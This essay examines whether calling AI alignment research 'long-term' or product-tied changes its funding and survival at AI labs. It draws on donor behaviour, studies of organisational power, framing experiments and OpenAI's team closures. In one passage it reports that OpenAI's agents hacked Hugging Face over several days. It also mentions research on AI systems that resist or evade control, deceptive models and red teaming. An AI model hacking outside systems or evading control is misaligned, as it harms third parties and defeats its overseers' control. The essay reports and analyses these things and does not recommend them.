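Donors clearly fund work out of concern about advanced AI, but they no longer describe that concern as long-term. Coefficient Giving justifies its growth by the possibility that transformative AI will arrive within a few years, and it has a team that plans for that case. Its call for new organisations, *Project Tailwind* (2026), opens by warning that the world is not ready. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's terms, these donors care about the capability of future systems and the extremity of the harm, and they think such systems and harms are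 close. A researcher might therefore find it harder to get funding for a project that would matter in thirty years than for one that promised results in three.

Most of this money also goes to groups outside the labs. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a new organisation that aims to put rigorous alignment research on a more equal footing with the leading labs. It will receive $108 million, plus up to $52 million more depending on its hiring and compute needs. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they are misaligned, is due more than $70 million over two years. Grants like these can sustain a line of research after a lab closes the team that began it, but they do not directly help the team.

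They may even weaken it. Coefficient Giving says that many people now at leading AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects, and it offers to fund them. Resolution's founders include Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Murfet, who, Resolution reports, gave up a tenured academic post to work on alignment. A lab that wants such people has to give them work they believe in, which is a reason to keep an alignment team that brings in no revenue. But if the lab disappoints them, they can now leave for projects outside it.

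Mission also matters to many staff already in the labs. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) reports that many of Anthropic's founders and employees have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and counts AI safety among its priorities. Cutting alignment research there would upset the people who run the company. But they have read the arguments and know the field, so they would presumably recognise alignment research whatever it was called.

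Labs also fund outside research. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million for The Alignment Project, a fund for independent researchers, and described alignment as critical to the company's mission. Such gifts may earn a company public credit at little cost, but they are weak evidence of how it treats its own teams. OpenAI was offering grants for research on superhuman AI while its own Superalignment team was reportedly short of compute.

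The donors' independence from AI companies is also limited. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes. Stan (2026) notes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that this projection assumed both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public. Anthropic has since done so. According to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, the company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity.

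A crash in AI valuations would therefore leave donors who hold AI shares with less to give just when labs were looking for things to cut, so philanthropy is weak protection against a crash. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading labs were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent passed on an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher.

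### Why distant risks may suit companies

AlgorithmWatch, a European research and advocacy organisation, argues that companies have reasons of their own to favour long-term work. Its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) accepts that long-term risks are real and that future people matter. It criticises longtermism, the idea that effects on the far future should dominate decisions today, and the calculations used to support it. In these calculations, even a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by all the people who might ever live, outweighs any harm to people alive now.

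Loi and colleagues think this way of setting priorities looks neutral but favours the companies. Almost everyone agrees that human extinction would be bad, so a company can oppose it without taking sides. Present harms raise harder questions about who holds power over whom, and answering those requires democratic decisions as well as technical fixes. Longtermism, they write, concentrates on "risks that don't threaten current business models or investor returns". They argue that profits will continue if AI stays controllable and won't matter if it doesn't, so the company pays nothing in the near term either way. It can also point to its safety research as proof of responsibility and avoid answering for what its products do now, such as manipulating users' emotions.

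The paper's evidence is mostly about influence outside the companies. It cites $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety, and a fellowship it funded that placed a technology adviser with a US senator who went on to help lead the Senate's work on AI. This shows that the cause has rich supporters, but not that executives protect long-term teams. The paper also does not compare what companies spend on different kinds of risk, though other critics have tried to estimate this by counting publications.

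The claim that the company faces no consequences also leaves out failures that are serious but survivable. In 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two outside groups to investigate. Redwood was known for its work on AI systems that resist or evade control, a subject that had seemed distant a few years earlier. Alignment research can embarrass a company through investigations like this one, or delay a launch if it finds that a new model behaves badly in tests.

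AlgorithmWatch could answer that OpenAI chose its own investigators, and that a company with that power can also decide not to be investigated. That is a fair point about accountability, but it doesn't support the claim that alignment research is harmless to business. That claim is most plausible for research on systems that nobody has built, and it becomes less plausible as those systems get closer to sale.

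The convenience of research to a company also depends mainly on its content. A study of deceptive behaviour in a current model is awkward for the company that sells it, whatever the study is called. The label could matter at the margin by letting a company present a defect in its product as a lesson about future systems. OpenAI did not do this with CriticGPT, since it put its own model's mistakes in the headline of the announcement. Even if executives find long-term research convenient, that only explains why they would tolerate it. It would explain why they pay for it only if the public credit were worth more than the researchers and compute would earn elsewhere.

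### Predictions that separate the two views

The view that the label protects research and the view that it exposes research to cuts lead to different expectations in several situations.

| Situation | If the label exposes work to cuts | If the label brings money and protection |
|---|---|---|
| Different people read the same proposal under two labels | The long-term version gets less, especially from people who know the field least | The long-term version gets at least as much from donors and executives who share the mission or want credit for it |
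| A team has nothing to show after a year | A long-term team loses posts and compute before a product-tied one | A long-term team keeps its resources until an agreed review, while a product-tied team loses them |
| A team relabels its work as product-tied | Its resources rise | It faces more frequent targets, and mission-minded staff leave |
| The public criticises a company's record on safety | Long-term teams gain little | Long-term teams gain, because they improve the company's standing |
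| A team's findings start to concern a product on sale | The team becomes safer, because managers can see its value | The team becomes less safe, because its work is no longer convenient |

Even if long-term teams are better funded and last longer, the cause could be their structure or source of money rather than the label. If being a separate unit protects them, a product-tied team with its own budget and a senior sponsor should last as long as a long-term team with the same advantages. Moving a long-term team into a product group should also remove its protection, even if its name stays the same. If a donor's money protects them, a team's resources should follow the grant, and the team should shrink when the grant ends. The label itself explains the difference only if long-term teams still do better than other teams with the same kind of research, position in the organisation and source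 of money.

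## The view that bargaining power decides and the label matters little

Scholars of organisational politics doubt that managers decide what to fund by judging the research, with the label as one of their clues, as both views so far assume. They argue that a unit keeps its money when other people in the company need something from it or a senior executive will fight for it. If they are right, an indispensable team can use any label, and an alignment team with no allies would close even if it called its work product safety.

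### Power as control of what others need

This account draws on resource dependence theory, which Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out in 1978 to explain how organisations deal with the suppliers, customers and governments they rely on. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry, Cobb and Aldrich, 2013) traces the theory's idea of power to the sociologist Richard Emerson. A has power over B to the extent that A controls something B values and cannot get elsewhere. Two parties can have power over each other, as when an AI company needs a cloud provider's chips and the provider needs the company's business.

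The same reasoning applies to departments. In *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations*, Hickson attributed a department's power to how well it copes with uncertainty, how hard it is to replace and how central it is to the work of others. An alignment team deals with a large uncertainty, but it isn't central if the sales and product groups can do their jobs without its answers.

Salancik and Pfeffer argued in *Who Gets Power--and How They Hold onto It* that this sort of politics helps an organisation face its real problems, while formal authority can shield it from them. If so, a safety team should gain influence when its subject becomes an urgent problem for the company, perhaps after a serious accident, though executives with secure positions may be slow to allow it.

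Wry and colleagues checked every article citing the 1978 book in 29 leading journals and found that the vast majority mentioned it only in passing. But researchers who tested the theory's predictions about mergers, alliances and company boards largely confirmed them.

### Power and budgets at a university

The best-known evidence about budgets inside an organisation comes from *Organizational Decision Making as a Political Process* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1974), which examined how the University of Illinois divided its general funds among 29 departments over 13 years. The study used general funds because administrators had more discretion over them than over earmarked money.

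The researchers measured each department's power in two ways. They asked department heads to rate every department, including their own, on an eight-point scale of how much it could influence decisions in its favour. They also counted each department's seats on 13 important committees. The ratings and total committee seats agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.61.

More powerful departments received a larger share of the budget, even after accounting for workload, national rank and number of faculty. Teaching workload also affected budgets, so the allocation was not purely political. But the more powerful a department was, the less its resources followed its workload and student demand.

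In a companion paper, the two researchers looked for the source of this power. Department heads ranked graduate students as the most valuable thing a department gave the university, and outside grants and contracts as the fourth. Yet a department's rated power correlated at 0.76 with the share of its faculty paid from earmarked outside money, and at only 0.14 with the amount of undergraduate teaching it did, although teaching was the university's main service.

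Power also mattered more for resources that were hard to get.

| Resource | Average scarcity rank (lower is scarcer) | Correlation with rated power |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate fellowships | 2.45 | 0.58 |
| University research grants | 3.20 | 0.56 |
| Appointments to a centre for advanced study | 3.89 | 0.36 |
| Summer fellowships for faculty | 4.37 | 0.15 |

The first three correlations fell to between 0.18 and 0.32 once the researchers controlled for objective criteria, so some of the pattern reflects real differences between departments. The researchers also could not rule out that a large budget helps a department win committee seats.

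Hills and Mahoney (1978), in *University Budgets and Organizational Decision Making*, found a similar effect of scarcity at the University of Minnesota. When money was plentiful, increases in discretionary funding followed the previous budget and workload. When it was scarce, the best predictor of increases was whether a unit had an advisory board of outsiders. Seats on university committees made no clear difference in those years, so outside support mattered rather than power in general. When Pfeffer and another colleague later compared two campuses of the University of California, power had stronger effects at the one with less money. Power had weaker effects at Stanford than at Illinois, perhaps because Stanford's provost judged requests against explicit criteria.

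Compute is scarce in AI labs, so in that respect their situation resembles the lean years more than the years of plenty. But an alignment team can rarely gain power by bringing in grants, as a physics department does. Even the largest donor to AI safety expected to give the whole field far less in 2026 than OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024.

### How Intel left memory chips

Universities allocate money through committees, while companies often use financial rules, which can change what a company does before its leaders have decided anything. Harvard management scholar Joseph Bower and Robert Burgelman, who studied the chipmaker Intel for twelve years, both describe strategy as the outcome of many separate decisions about resources.

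Burgelman, in *Strategy Is Destiny*, treats a company as an ecology in which projects compete to survive. The ordinary budget process favours projects that fit the official strategy. Projects that begin outside that strategy need managers to champion them, first by finding resources and then by persuading top executives to widen the strategy. A project that stays outside the strategy may linger alongside the main business, but it becomes "resource starved".

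Intel's founders started the company in 1968 to make memory chips. It also developed microprocessors, but most people there saw them as a sideshow, according to Commoncog's *Intel's Near Death Moment*. The memory developers had a new building in Oregon, while the processor designers had a corner of an old factory.

The two products competed for the same production lines. According to Innovation Zen's *Strategy and Resource Allocation* (2006), production managers met every month to divide factory capacity based on each product's expected sales and gross margin. When Japanese companies started a price war in memory chips, margins fell, and the managers gave more capacity to other products at one meeting after another. Intel could therefore stop being a memory company without anyone at these meetings having to decide that it should.

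Intel's leaders decided to leave the memory chip business in mid-1985. Andy Grove, then a senior executive, asked the chief executive, Gordon Moore, what a new boss would do in their place, and Moore answered that a new boss would get out of memory chips. By then, memory chips made up only 4% of Intel's sales, according to Innosight's summary of an article by Bower and Clark Gilbert.

Memory chips were still taking a third of Intel's research spending. The monthly rule applied to factories, not laboratories, where an old belief protected memory research. Engineers called memories Intel's "technology drivers" because the company perfected each new manufacturing process on memory chips before using it for anything else. Even after the decision to leave the memory business, the manager Grove had put in charge of the exit persuaded him to finish developing a memory chip that both men knew Intel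 would not sell. What happened in the laboratories is consistent with the view that a label can protect research. However, Grove's own explanation, quoted by Commoncog, was emotional attachment, and the research also had managers to defend it.

The case has other limits. *Revisiting the Theory of Intra-Organizational Ecology and Organizational Change* notes that it concerns one company, which Burgelman admitted may have been lucky, and that Intel could convert its factories from memory chips to processors fairly easily. Information from lower in the company also mattered, since Stanford Graduate School of Business (1996) reports that managers returning from Japan brought the first hints that Intel should leave the memory-chip business.

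Compute is probably even easier to convert than a chip factory, because the same processors can run an alignment experiment one day and serve customers the next. If a lab rationed compute by expected margin, an alignment team would lose its share without anyone judging its research. Such a rule puts any new project at a disadvantage, since a project can seldom show a return before it has had enough resources to produce one. Much alignment research would never show a financial return, so it would need a guaranteed share of compute outside the rule and somebody powerful enough to enforce that guarantee.

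### What gives a safety team power

The right to stop a launch is a safety team's most obvious source of power, because delay costs the company revenue. But if the chief executive can easily overrule the team or get approval from another group, the team has little power in Emerson's terms, because the company can get what it needs elsewhere. Putting the right in writing helps, but it doesn't end the bargaining. *Hidden Power in Formalized Structures*, a dissertation on how the US government reimburses universities for research overheads, argues that bargaining power affected the payments beyond what the formal rules would explain.

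Executives have less control over requirements that come from outside. If a regulator or a large customer insists on a safety assessment, the company has to provide one, but it may be able to give the job to a product group or an outside assessor instead of the existing team. The requirement could then preserve the work while the team disappears, which is absorption rather than closure.

A company may also satisfy an outside demand on paper, and a team that supplies only this formality is easy to replace. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who work in or close to red teaming, which is deliberately attacking an AI system to expose its faults. In their review of earlier research, they warn that organisations may adopt AI safety policies without matching practices, and that red teaming can become a formality.

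Public approval is an even weaker source of power. Wry and colleagues explain that, in resource dependence theory, outsiders' approval matters mainly when they also control money, materials or information that the organisation needs. Newspaper criticism of a lab would therefore do little to help its alignment team unless customers, investors or recruits acted on it.

A large compute allocation can make a team more vulnerable, because other teams want the compute. A few theorists who need little compute may survive for years without allies, because closing their team would free so little of it. A team promised as much compute as OpenAI promised its Superalignment team needs strong defenders at every budget review.

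Much then depends on who those defenders are and whether they stay. A team that relies on one executive's conviction can lose all its support when that executive leaves, however good its research. Burgelman's account suggests that sponsors help most lastingly by getting the work into the company's official strategy, where it no longer needs a personal defender. Reorganisations can damage safety work even when nobody means to cut it. Ren and colleagues cite research on responsible AI in which reorganisations broke up working relationships and lost what teams had learned.

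Of OpenAI's two tools for checking code, the Codex reviewer had the stronger position. That could be entirely because of its users, whatever its developers called it. Withdrawing it would have upset paying customers, whereas CriticGPT was meant for OpenAI's own raters.

### Labels as moves in a negotiation

Supporters of the bargaining view can also explain why labels and budgets might be correlated. Teams and managers choose labels to suit their position, so a label may result from bargaining rather than affect its outcome.

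The term "basic research" has a longer history of such use. Calvert (2004), in *The Idea of 'Basic Research' in Language and Practice*, interviewed British and American scientists and policy-makers and identified six definitions in current use. In a later paper, described in Science|Business' *Yes, but what do you mean by basic research?*, Calvert drew on talks with 49 researchers and policy-makers and concluded that the term offers "a flexible repertoire of characteristics", from which both groups select what will protect their interests and scientific ideals. For example, a scientist who does not want to work for a business can call the research pure. The sociologist Steve Hoffman similarly observes that people may treat research as basic in one setting and applied in another.

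An alignment team has similar reasons to vary how it describes its work. It might call the work long-term when a product manager wants help with a release, and stress immediate uses when it asks for compute. The two descriptions of OpenAI's Codex reviewer, dated a day apart, show how easily the emphasis can change.

Calvert's interviews show how people use a label but don't measure how much money it brings them. They also count against the view that labels do nothing, because people probably wouldn't choose their words so carefully if they thought nobody would respond to them. Schauz (2014) observes that "basic research" is still a very common category despite years of criticism of the concept. It may survive because it is useful in arguments about money.

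In a later analysis of the Illinois departments, Pfeffer and Salancik found that departments that argued for budget criteria favourable to themselves got more from committees of department representatives. The benefit was greatest for departments that were already powerful, and for resources that were less scarce and less important. When administrators divided the general funds, the tactic tended to reduce a department's share, especially if the department was powerful.

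Arguing about criteria is similar to labelling research, though not identical. If the finding also applies to labels, a well-chosen one would mainly benefit the teams that need the help least. It might even backfire with executives who recognise it as special pleading.

### How a label can lead to power

The bargaining view is weakest at explaining where a team's power comes from. Executives who set up a launch review decide which teams belong on it. They may leave out a team that describes its subject as future superhuman systems, because the model awaiting release is not superhuman. A team with the same researchers and methods that calls itself product safety seems an obvious member. Once the review exists, authority explains which team survives, but the teams' labels helped determine which of them got that authority.

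Some invented figures show how large this indirect effect could be. Suppose that a team with launch authority has an 80% chance of lasting three years and a team without it has a 40% chance, whatever either is called. Suppose also that a product-tied label gives a team a 60% chance of receiving authority, and a long-term label a 20% chance. Their chances of lasting three years are then

product-tied: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 64%

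long-term: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 48%.

In this example, changing the label at the start would have changed a team's chance of survival by 16 percentage points, but a researcher who compared only teams with equal authority would find no effect.

Labels can also affect what executives notice. According to Wry and colleagues, Pfeffer and Salancik held that managers interpret outside demands selectively, in line with their training and experience, and that once managers notice a demand, power goes to the people who can deal with it. An executive who classifies alignment as "long-term" may not think of the alignment team when a regulator asks about deception in a model already on sale, even if nobody else in the company could answer.

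So power and labels are not fully rival explanations. The bargaining view is reduced to the claim that a label matters only through the power it helps a team get. If that is right, a new label would not help a team that remained just as easy to ignore.

### Teams that should fail under any name

The most distinctive prediction of the bargaining view is that teams working on the present harms of products on sale should fail as often as long-term teams when they can only give advice. If closeness to products protects research instead, those teams should be fairly safe. The responsible AI teams that companies have closed are therefore an important test, provided that one can find out how much authority they had.

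If bargaining power decides which teams survive, long-term teams should last when a launch cannot go ahead without them or when customers rely on their tools. A team should lose resources after its sponsor leaves, after a rule that required its work lapses, or after another group learns to do the same job. Renaming the team should make no difference unless the new name comes with new authority. When compute becomes scarcer, the teams with the least bargaining power should lose the most, whether their work is long-term or near-term. Funding and publications should depend on what a company needs from its researchers rather than on how distant the risks are.

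These predictions can easily become true by definition if a team's power is inferred from whether it survived. Pfeffer and Salancik reduced this risk by counting committee seats, which anyone could check without looking at the budget. A similar study of an AI lab would record, before any cuts, whether a team could block a release, which executive it reported to, who used its work and whether another group could supply it. If teams labelled long-term still closed sooner than product-tied teams that matched them on these measures, the bargaining view would be wrong that the label matters little.

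## Does wording alone change what gets funded?

An experiment can isolate the effect of wording by showing everyone the same proposal and randomly assigning which label they see. Comparisons between real teams can't fully separate a label from the topic, people and authority that come with it. No published experiment seems to have tested labels for alignment research on people who set budgets at AI labs. The closest evidence comes from studies of money, climate messages, news about AI, and research grants. Some of these studies changed much more than the wording, and few of the participants had a budget to divide.

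### Dates and delays

In *Four Score and Seven Years from Now*, Read, Frederick and colleagues (2005) asked people to choose between a smaller sum of money sooner and a larger sum later, and varied only how the times were worded. Some participants saw calendar dates and others saw the same times as delays. One question offered £370 on 26 September 2003 or £450 on 25 June 2004, a return of about 30% a year for waiting the extra nine months ((450/370)^(12/9) ≈ 1.30). Of the participants who saw dates, 60% chose to wait, compared with 29% of those who saw "4 months" and "13 months" and 14% of those who saw the delays in weeks.

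The gap also appeared when participants filled in a missing amount or time, and when two participants, drawn at random, received the sum they had chosen.

| Experiment | Participants | Chose the later sum: dates | Chose the later sum: delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary money | 86 | 59% | 27% (months), 19% (weeks) |
| Filling in a missing amount or time | 160 | 48% (implied) | 24% (implied) |
| Chance of real payment | 59 | 65% | 22% |
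| Some saw both date and delay | 88 | 40% | 19% (delay only), 21% (both) |

Read and colleagues could not identify a single cause of the date/delay effect. Dates may draw attention to when the money arrives, while delays draw attention to the wait. People may also underestimate the time between two dates. In an informal test in December, students learned that a 12-week-old baby weighed 13 pounds and guessed its later weight. They guessed 24.7 pounds for "May 5" but 29.3 pounds for "36 weeks old", only about three weeks later. Bröder and Krauß have since examined whether the cause lies in how people perceive time (*Nailing down the perceptual explanation of the date/delay effect in temporal discounting*, 2026).

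These experiments are strong evidence that wording can change a decision about time when the facts are identical. They apply less directly to the label "long-term", which gives neither a date nor a delay, than to how an alignment team states its timeline. The team may win more patience by promising results "by June 2029" than by promising them "in two and a half years". That advantage may not last at a lab, because participants who saw both the date and the delay chose much as if they had seen only the delay, and an executive who reviews budgets every quarter will probably work out the delay from the date.

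### Making distant events feel close

A long-term label might influence executives even if it gives no date. According to construal-level theory in psychology, people think about distant events more abstractly, in terms of purposes rather than practical steps, and this affects what they do. An executive who reads "long-term" might therefore picture a project's overall aim but not its next experiment.

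*Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) tested the first part of the theory using data from 78 laboratories on how abstractly 11,775 people described actions. Among the 2,941 people in the experiment on distance in time, the effect was 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original 1998 study. With an effect of 0.92, a random person thinking about the distant future would give a more abstract answer than a random person thinking about the near future about 74% of the time. With an effect of 0.08, this would happen about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

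Defenders of the theory dispute this result. A commentary, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, attributes it to inattentive participants, faulty translations and weak or confusing manipulations of distance. It also reports a reanalysis and a new study in which distance in time had an effect. Neither side's result would settle the question about budgets, because the studies measure how abstractly people think, not how they allocate money. But if the effect is as small as Calderon and colleagues found, it can't explain much about which teams lose their compute.

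*The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) reviews evidence that most people already see climate change as happening now and nearby, and that making it feel closer does not reliably lead them to do more. This challenges the common assumption that people fail to act because climate change seems far away. *Distance to climate change consequences reduces willingness to engage in low-cost mitigation* notes that surveys consistently link greater social and spatial distance with less willingness to act, while experiments give mixed results. The survey results may partly reflect the kind of people who feel close to the problem, just as a comparison of lab teams may reflect who chooses to work on what.

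The largest experiment, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, compared 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Making climate change feel closer raised belief in it by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale, more than any other intervention. But it also appeared to reduce the number of trees participants earned for a planting charity by doing a tedious online task. The interventions that reduced tree planting were also the longest, so some participants may have run out of time or patience. Adjusting for time did not remove all of the negative effects, though. Similarly, an executive could come to believe more strongly in alignment research without giving it more compute.

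In *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging*, Nobel and Hiscox (2025) got a better result from a small change in wording. An Australian bank emailed 12,985 homeowners in wildfire-prone areas about protecting their property. Naming the customer's suburb doubled the share who clicked for more information, from 0.48% (31 people) to 0.96% (62 people). However, clicking takes almost no effort, and the change concerned place rather than time. *The effects of a temporal framing manipulation on environmentalism* reports two studies that largely failed to replicate an earlier finding about environmental messages that focused on the past or the future.

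The most useful of these experiments for a lab measured support for research funding and took account of how much people already knew. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had some participants spend about six minutes writing a story, with an AI system's help, about their own lives after cuts to medical training grants. In the story, the wait to see a specialist was 14 months. One comparison group read an expert's story about a girl cured of cancer by a new treatment, and another used the same AI system to write about something unrelated.

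| Topic and sample | Compared with | Change in how close the issue felt | Change in policy support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding, 1,007 people | Expert's story | +0.36 | +0.16 |
| Science funding, 1,007 people | Unrelated writing | +0.80 | +0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite security, 894 people | Expert's story | +0.38 | +0.54 |
| Satellite security, 894 people | Unrelated writing | +0.90 | +0.67 |

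The changes are in standard deviations. For science funding, nearly all the change in support came from people who knew little about the subject. The effect was close to zero among those who rated their familiarity above 2 on a seven-point scale. For satellite security, the more familiar group also changed its views, so some knowledge of a subject does not always prevent an effect.

An executive who has funded an alignment team for years is far more familiar with its work than someone who scores 3 out of 7 is with science funding. The pattern for science funding therefore suggests that wording would affect this executive less than it would affect a new finance chief or board member, which fits the prediction that a label matters most to people who know the work least. The support is indirect, though, because writing about one's own life for six minutes supplies vivid detail that a label does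 not.

### Existential risk and present harms

Labels might also affect how a lab divides money between alignment and responsible AI. Critics often say that talk of existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) distracts people from the harm AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025) tested this claim in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines, with short opening texts, about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how large their impact would be.

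Headlines about existential risk made AI seem more capable of causing catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The main exception was the second experiment, in which people who had read these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. In the third and largest experiment, people who had read them rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance.

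This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry. But compute and staff positions are limited, and an executive could move ten positions from responsible AI to alignment while staying just as worried about biased software. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't settle questions about funding and institutional agendas.

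Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. They argue that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise more public concern than messages about extinction. But these messages describe different harms, so the comparison can't show what happens when the same research gets a new label.

### How reviewers treat novelty and promotional words

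Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran an experiment at a US medical school for *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016). They recruited 142 accomplished researchers to judge 150 grant proposals on endocrine disease. Each researcher scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, without knowing who had written them, for a total of 2,130 scores.

Reviewers whose expertise was furthest from a proposal scored it about one point higher than those whose expertise was closest. Reviewers were assigned at random, so the distance in expertise caused the difference in scores. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because specialists notice more faults. A research director who understands alignment may therefore be harder to mislead with a label but still judge the proposal more harshly.

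The result on novelty is correlational, because researchers can't randomly vary a proposal's originality while keeping the rest of it the same. Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty by the share of a proposal's pairs of subject keywords that had never appeared together in the medical literature. In 689 scores for which they had detailed information about the applicants, the most novel proposals scored an estimated 2.67 points lower than the least novel. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth. Among the more conventional proposals, slightly more novelty was associated with higher scores. The most novel proposals may also have been worse in ways the researchers could not measure.

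Specialists and outsiders penalised novelty to a similar degree, so if managers treat "long-term" as a sign of unfamiliar work, expertise might protect a team less than the experiment on science funding suggests. But a project can be long-term without being novel, for example if it uses familiar methods on a problem that is decades away.

Studies of promotional words examine wording more directly. In *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science*, Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 139 promotional words, such as "unique" and "groundbreaking", appeared in funded and rejected applications. Their sample included 13,520 applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, 2,649 to the US National Institutes of Health and 561 to the US National Science Foundation. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, each additional promotional word per hundred words was associated with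 46% higher odds of funding, after adjustment for the applicant's record and other application features. For an application with a 15% chance of funding, that would mean a chance of about 20%. *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* reports a similar association in more than 11,000 biomedical applications.

Neither study shows that adding promotional words wins funding. Applications with more of them also combined earlier research in more unusual ways and, when funded, led to papers in more highly cited journals, so the words may partly reflect better ideas. In a computer experiment, Peng and colleagues replaced promotional words with neutral synonyms, and positive sentiment fell in most applications. However, they measured sentiment with a language model, and no reviewer read the altered versions. Sentiment also stopped predicting funding at the Novo Nordisk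 Foundation once the researchers accounted for the number of promotional words, which casts doubt on the idea that the words work by making a proposal sound positive.

A few of the 139 words concern time, including "urgent", "timely" and "immediate". Peng and colleagues combined all the words in one measure, so their main result can't show whether words about time help. Grant reviewers also usually judge an application once, while a lab executive sees the same team again next quarter and can ask what it has produced, so promotional words may lose their effect after a year of disappointing results.

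### An experiment with people who set budgets

A better test would give the same alignment proposals, under different labels, to managers who allocate research budgets at AI companies. Researchers should be able to describe each proposal honestly as either long-term or product-tied, as they could with CriticGPT. Each manager would review twelve of these proposals, along with four ordinary product projects that compete for the same pool of compute. A computer would randomly give each alignment proposal a long-term label, a product-tied label or no label, and leave the methods, staff and costs unchanged. The unlabelled version would help show whether a gap between the other two came from a penalty for "long-term" or a bonus for "product".

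Half of the proposals would also give a delivery date. If managers use the label to guess when results will arrive, the date should shrink the gap. No manager would see the same proposal twice, since that would reveal the experiment's purpose.

Managers would score each proposal from 1 to 10 and then answer four questions.

| Question | What the answers could reveal |
|---|---|
| How would you divide the compute among all sixteen projects? | Whether the label matters when one project's gain is another's loss |
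| If the pool shrank by a quarter, which projects would lose compute? | Whether the label matters more when resources are scarce |
| Where should each team sit, and should it have a say over releases? | Whether the label affects a team's position and authority |
| When will each project pay off, and how likely is it to succeed? | Whether managers take "long-term" to mean late, speculative or both |

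The question about timing should come last, so it doesn't prompt managers to think about dates before they divide the compute. To give the choices some real consequences, the company could pick one manager at random and carry out their allocation with a small pool of real compute.

The scores from the medical school give a rough idea of how many managers this would take. After removing the average differences between reviewers and between proposals, Boudreau and colleagues found that scores still varied with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference between two labels at the usual 5% level, an experiment needs about

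2 × (2.8 × 1.7 / 0.5)² ≈ 181

scores per label. With three labels and twelve scores from each manager, that is about 45 managers. Finding out whether a delivery date removes a half-point gap would take about four times as many, or roughly 180. Few labs have that many people with authority over research budgets, so several companies would have to take part. Students or members of the public would be easier to recruit, but they are the people whose reactions earlier studies have already measured.

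The managers should also come back for several simulated quarterly reviews. At each one, they would read progress reports that were the same whatever the project's label, then divide the compute again. If the gap closed as the results came in, the label would matter mainly at the start of a project. If it persisted, managers would still be favouring or penalising projects for their label despite having better information.

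Even then, the managers would be judging teams they don't know. To test the label on familiar teams, a lab could randomly assign one of several accurate descriptions to the cover page of each real budget request, with the teams' consent. A single review at one lab would cover too few teams to give a precise answer, but several labs could pool their results over a year or two. If the label changed budgets for anonymous proposals but not for familiar teams, it would matter most when a lab is deciding whether to create a team or when a new executive takes over.

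## Do teams with distant missions close sooner than teams tied to products?

Until someone runs such an experiment, the main evidence about real teams is the record of which ones closed and when. OpenAI has closed three teams whose missions concerned future AI systems, and reportedly a fourth. The shortest-lived lasted ten months. Twitter, Microsoft and Meta closed teams that worked on the present harms of their products, most of which had lasted longer than the OpenAI teams. Two alignment teams, at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have lasted longer than any of the teams OpenAI closed. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 does not count as a closure because it was a personnel dispute.

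### OpenAI's teams for future systems

OpenAI's Superalignment team, announced on 5 July 2023, had an unusually clear long-term label. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI said that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, seemed far off but could arrive within the decade. It gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems of controlling such systems, and distinguished this goal from existing work on the safety of ChatGPT and on misuse, bias and disinformation.

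The team lasted ten of its planned 48 months. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. On 17 May, Fortune (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into its wider research. According to *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), some of the remaining staff moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. Leike joined Anthropic to continue the same line of research.

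Many others left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told Goldman that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work. By August 2024, only about 16 remained. Kokotajlo thought the others had given up one by one as the company turned towards products.

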